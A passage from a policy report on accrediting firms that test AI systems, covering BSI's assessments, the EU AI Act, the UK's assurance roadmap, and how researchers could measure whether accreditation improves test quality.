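| A company's management system | Certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI | The company has a system for managing its AI | How its chatbot responds to harmful requests |
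| Risk management for one product | BSI's AI Risk Management Assessment | The developer identifies and manages the product's risks | How large the remaining risks are |
| Performance of one application | BSI's assessment for language-model applications | How the finished application scored on the chosen measures | Behaviour that those measures leave out |
| A product's conformity with the law | BSI's planned assessments of high-risk biometric AI | The product meets the requirements assessed | Risks outside those requirements |

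The performance assessment comes closest to the tests in this report's main example, a bank's chatbot. BSI tests the finished application with the customer's own data, prompts and safeguards. Its measures can include correctness, factual consistency, relevance, toxicity and summary quality. A chatbot could score well on all five and still explain how to hide cash from the authorities, so the bank would also have to ask for a refusal test.

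The biometric scheme shows why a buyer should check an assessor's legal status. Under the EU's AI Act, some high-risk systems need a formal certificate that only a **notified body**, an organisation designated by a member state, can issue. BSI is still working towards designation, and until then its service is a pilot that helps developers prepare. The EU has given developers more time by moving the deadline for these requirements from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027.

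Accreditation can also apply to organisations that issue certificates. BSI was the first organisation that UKAS accredited to certify management systems against ISO/IEC 42001. UKAS assesses such organisations under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that audit and certify management systems, rather than ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing and calibration laboratories. A developer's certificate from BSI is therefore not evidence that an accredited laboratory tested its model.

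### How to find out whether accreditation improves results

Researchers could measure the effect of accreditation by giving accredited and unaccredited firms the same proficiency test, such as labelling a set of stored chatbot responses, and comparing their results. The four published comparisons between government institutes cannot provide this evidence because none scored its participants.

AI TAP's first five firms would be too few for a useful comparison. Suppose five accredited firms are compared with five unaccredited ones, and only two firms fail, both unaccredited. If accreditation made no difference, both failures would still fall in the unaccredited group by chance about 22% of the time. Even with 40 firms in each group, if 90% of one group and 75% of the other passed, the 95% interval for the 15-point difference would run from about −1 to 31 points.

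A larger study could still mislead, because firms choose whether to seek accreditation. For example, large firms might pass 90% of the time and small firms 70%, regardless of accreditation. If 80% of accredited firms are large and only 20% of unaccredited ones are, the accredited group will pass 86% of the time and the unaccredited group 74%. The 12-point gap would come entirely from firm size. Researchers could compare firms of similar size, but differences in experience, staff pay and the difficulty of their usual work could still create a gap.

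The bias can also favour unaccredited laboratories. Accreditation bodies may require the laboratories they accredit to take part in proficiency tests, as NATA has done, while unaccredited laboratories can choose whether to take part. If only the most careful unaccredited laboratories volunteer, the study will make unaccredited laboratories in general look better than they are.

Testing the same firms before and after accreditation would remove some of these differences. Suppose firms that gain accreditation improve from 70% to 85%, while firms that never apply improve from 70% to 80% over the same period. If both groups would otherwise have improved equally, accreditation would account for at most five of the 15 points. But a firm may apply just after hiring better staff, who would have improved its results anyway.

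A fairer comparison is possible when more firms apply than the assessors can examine at once. The accreditor could draw lots to decide who goes first, then test all the applicants before the second group's assessments begin. Because the order is random, the two groups should be similar apart from the assessment. This would require many applicants, so several countries might have to combine their data.

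The material should also resemble ordinary work. A firm that knows it is taking a proficiency test may assign its best people, so a cooperating customer could hire each firm to test a chatbot with ten planted weaknesses, without revealing that they were planted. The number each firm found would reflect how it chooses tests, runs them and reads the logs, as well as how it labels responses. The firms would have to agree to such checks beforehand, but they wouldn't know which customer was part of the study.

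Results from water or medical laboratories would only partly show whether accreditation works for AI testers. If accredited laboratories did better in those fields, the reason might be regular calibration against reference materials, which AI testers lack for most safety measurements. It might also be better records and supervision, which AI testers could adopt. A study would need to separate these causes before anyone could apply its result to AI.

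### The case for accrediting testers now

Supporters of accreditation argue first that companies struggle to identify good AI testing firms. AI Verify Foundation told The Straits Times that this is because there is no agreed definition of a qualified firm. The number of firms adds to the problem. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the UK's technology ministry, DSIT, counts more than 524 companies in the British market for AI assurance, the broader business of checking whether AI systems are trustworthy.

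The heads of two testing firms described the uneven quality of tests. Alex Leung, a co-founder of Vulcan, said that many testers may just run public datasets or generic attack prompts against a client's system. He considers this a useful start but thinks a proper test must fit the application's tools, data and likely attackers. Seah Hee Chuan, the chief executive of Knovel Engineering, said that firms' methods vary in depth and breadth. Both firms have since gained accreditation and benefit from its reputation. Even so, a customer who can't tell a generic test from a tailored one has good reason to choose the cheaper one, which would take business away from careful testers.

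Legal requirements strengthen the case for accreditation. Some high-risk systems need an outside assessment before they can enter the EU market, and the EU's code of practice requires qualified independent evaluators for the most capable models, with some exceptions. Without an agreed procedure for deciding who is qualified, the decision may fall to the developer, which has an interest in choosing an undemanding evaluator.

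Demand for accreditation is weaker evidence that it works. BSI, which sells assessments, cites research in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an outside organisation had validated them. This shows that accreditation might sell, but not that the extra trust would be justified.

### Why the United Kingdom decided to wait

The British government considered the same problem in 2025 and chose a slower route. In its roadmap, it weighed three ways to improve the quality of AI assurance. *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), an article from ICAEW, the accountants' professional body, describes all three in detail.

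| Model | What it would check | Main advantage | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | An individual's knowledge, skills or experience | Employers can show that their staff are qualified | Skills change quickly, and training providers must first create the courses |
| Process certification | One procedure, such as a performance test or bias audit | Procedures become more consistent | It could be expensive and soon out of date |
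| Accreditation | A firm's competence, impartiality and consistency | UKAS could give good firms a credible mark | Few technical standards exist, and their scope is limited |

The government was especially wary of process certification, noting that the time and cost of certifying cybersecurity products had deterred many firms. Tech Monitor reports that the government rejected process certification in the short term and did not consider accreditation viable in the immediate future. Burges Salmon, a law firm, describes both as longer-term goals.

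The UK government therefore began with individuals. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025) explains that professionalising an occupation usually involves training or certification, and can also include codes of conduct, membership bodies and standard practices. The government was cautious here too, since it thought a regulated industry body and professional standard might be premature.

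The AI Assurance Consortium, chaired by BCS, the professional body for computing, began this work in June 2026. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) lists three tasks for its first year: a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a map of the information that testers need from their clients. A professional certification scheme could follow, beginning with AI auditing.

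The drawback of starting with people is that a qualified tester can work for a firm that deletes failed runs or lets the sales team choose which scores to publish. Examining the firm, but not the individual, could reveal these problems. The third task, however, would help every kind of scheme, because even an excellent laboratory can't identify the system under test if the client won't say which version is running.

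### Is accreditation premature?

The UK's objection that there are too few standards is persuasive against a broad accreditation for "AI safety testing", because assessors would have no agreed way to decide whether a firm could measure every danger that term suggests. The objection is weaker against accreditation for a narrow test with a clear purpose. An assessor can check whether a firm keeps its logs, validates its grader against human labels and reports failed calls, even if experts still disagree about how to measure a model's ability to help terrorists. AI TAP takes this approach by recognising specific competencies.

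Schemes can also begin before their methods are settled. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), by the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, found that certification in cybersecurity and sustainability continued to mature as organisations adjusted, introduced and discontinued schemes. However, a weak early scheme can be hard to replace once companies have written it into their contracts, so an accreditor should publish the conditions under which it would change or withdraw its criteria.

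#### Procedures that soon become outdated

AI TAP accreditation lasts for 12 months, after which a firm must apply again and meet any new criteria. A year may be too long for some tests. On the day the first five firms received recognition, IMDA published a separate starter kit for testing AI agents. Testers using it are expected to examine the agent's actions throughout a task as well as its final output. A customer with an agent to test should ask whether assessors examined the firm against this kit or only the earlier one for language-model applications.

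Ng called the new kit a "living document", according to CNA's *Singapore forms task force to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyber threats*, and IMDA plans to update it as methods improve. Accreditors can make their own criteria last longer by assessing how a firm updates its tests. For example, they could require the firm to review its list of attack prompts before every test and record the changes, since a list may be useless within months.

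#### The cost to small firms

Accreditation takes time even when it is free. If preparing an application takes 200 hours and each employee works 1,700 hours a year, the application takes up about 2.4% of annual working time at a firm with five employees and 0.02% at a firm with 500. AI TAP charges no application or accreditation fees, but its requirements for a track record and financial sustainability may exclude a capable new firm. CREST's applicants may have to prepare for two accreditations at once.

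An accreditor could lower this cost by letting a small firm seek accreditation for only one kind of test. It could also accept evidence from work the firm has already done, such as logs and grader checks, so that staff don't have to create documents just for the assessor. It shouldn't relax the technical requirements, because a customer would have no way to know that a small firm had passed an easier assessment.

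#### Competence in a poor test

Assessors who check only whether staff followed the written procedure would find nothing wrong with a test that measures refusals by counting apologies. Accreditation could then make the test more harmful, because customers would have more confidence in a meaningless score. The validation requirement in ISO/IEC 17025 prevents this only if the assessors understand AI well enough to question how the testing firm validated its test.

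Accreditors can rely less on assessors' judgement by giving applicants a practical test. They could supply one chatbot that apologises before giving harmful answers, another that fails only in long conversations, and a third that is safe. A firm that rated the first chatbot safe would have to repair its grader before being accredited. Accreditors would need to replace the chatbots regularly, since a firm that knew the planted faults could prepare for those and miss others.
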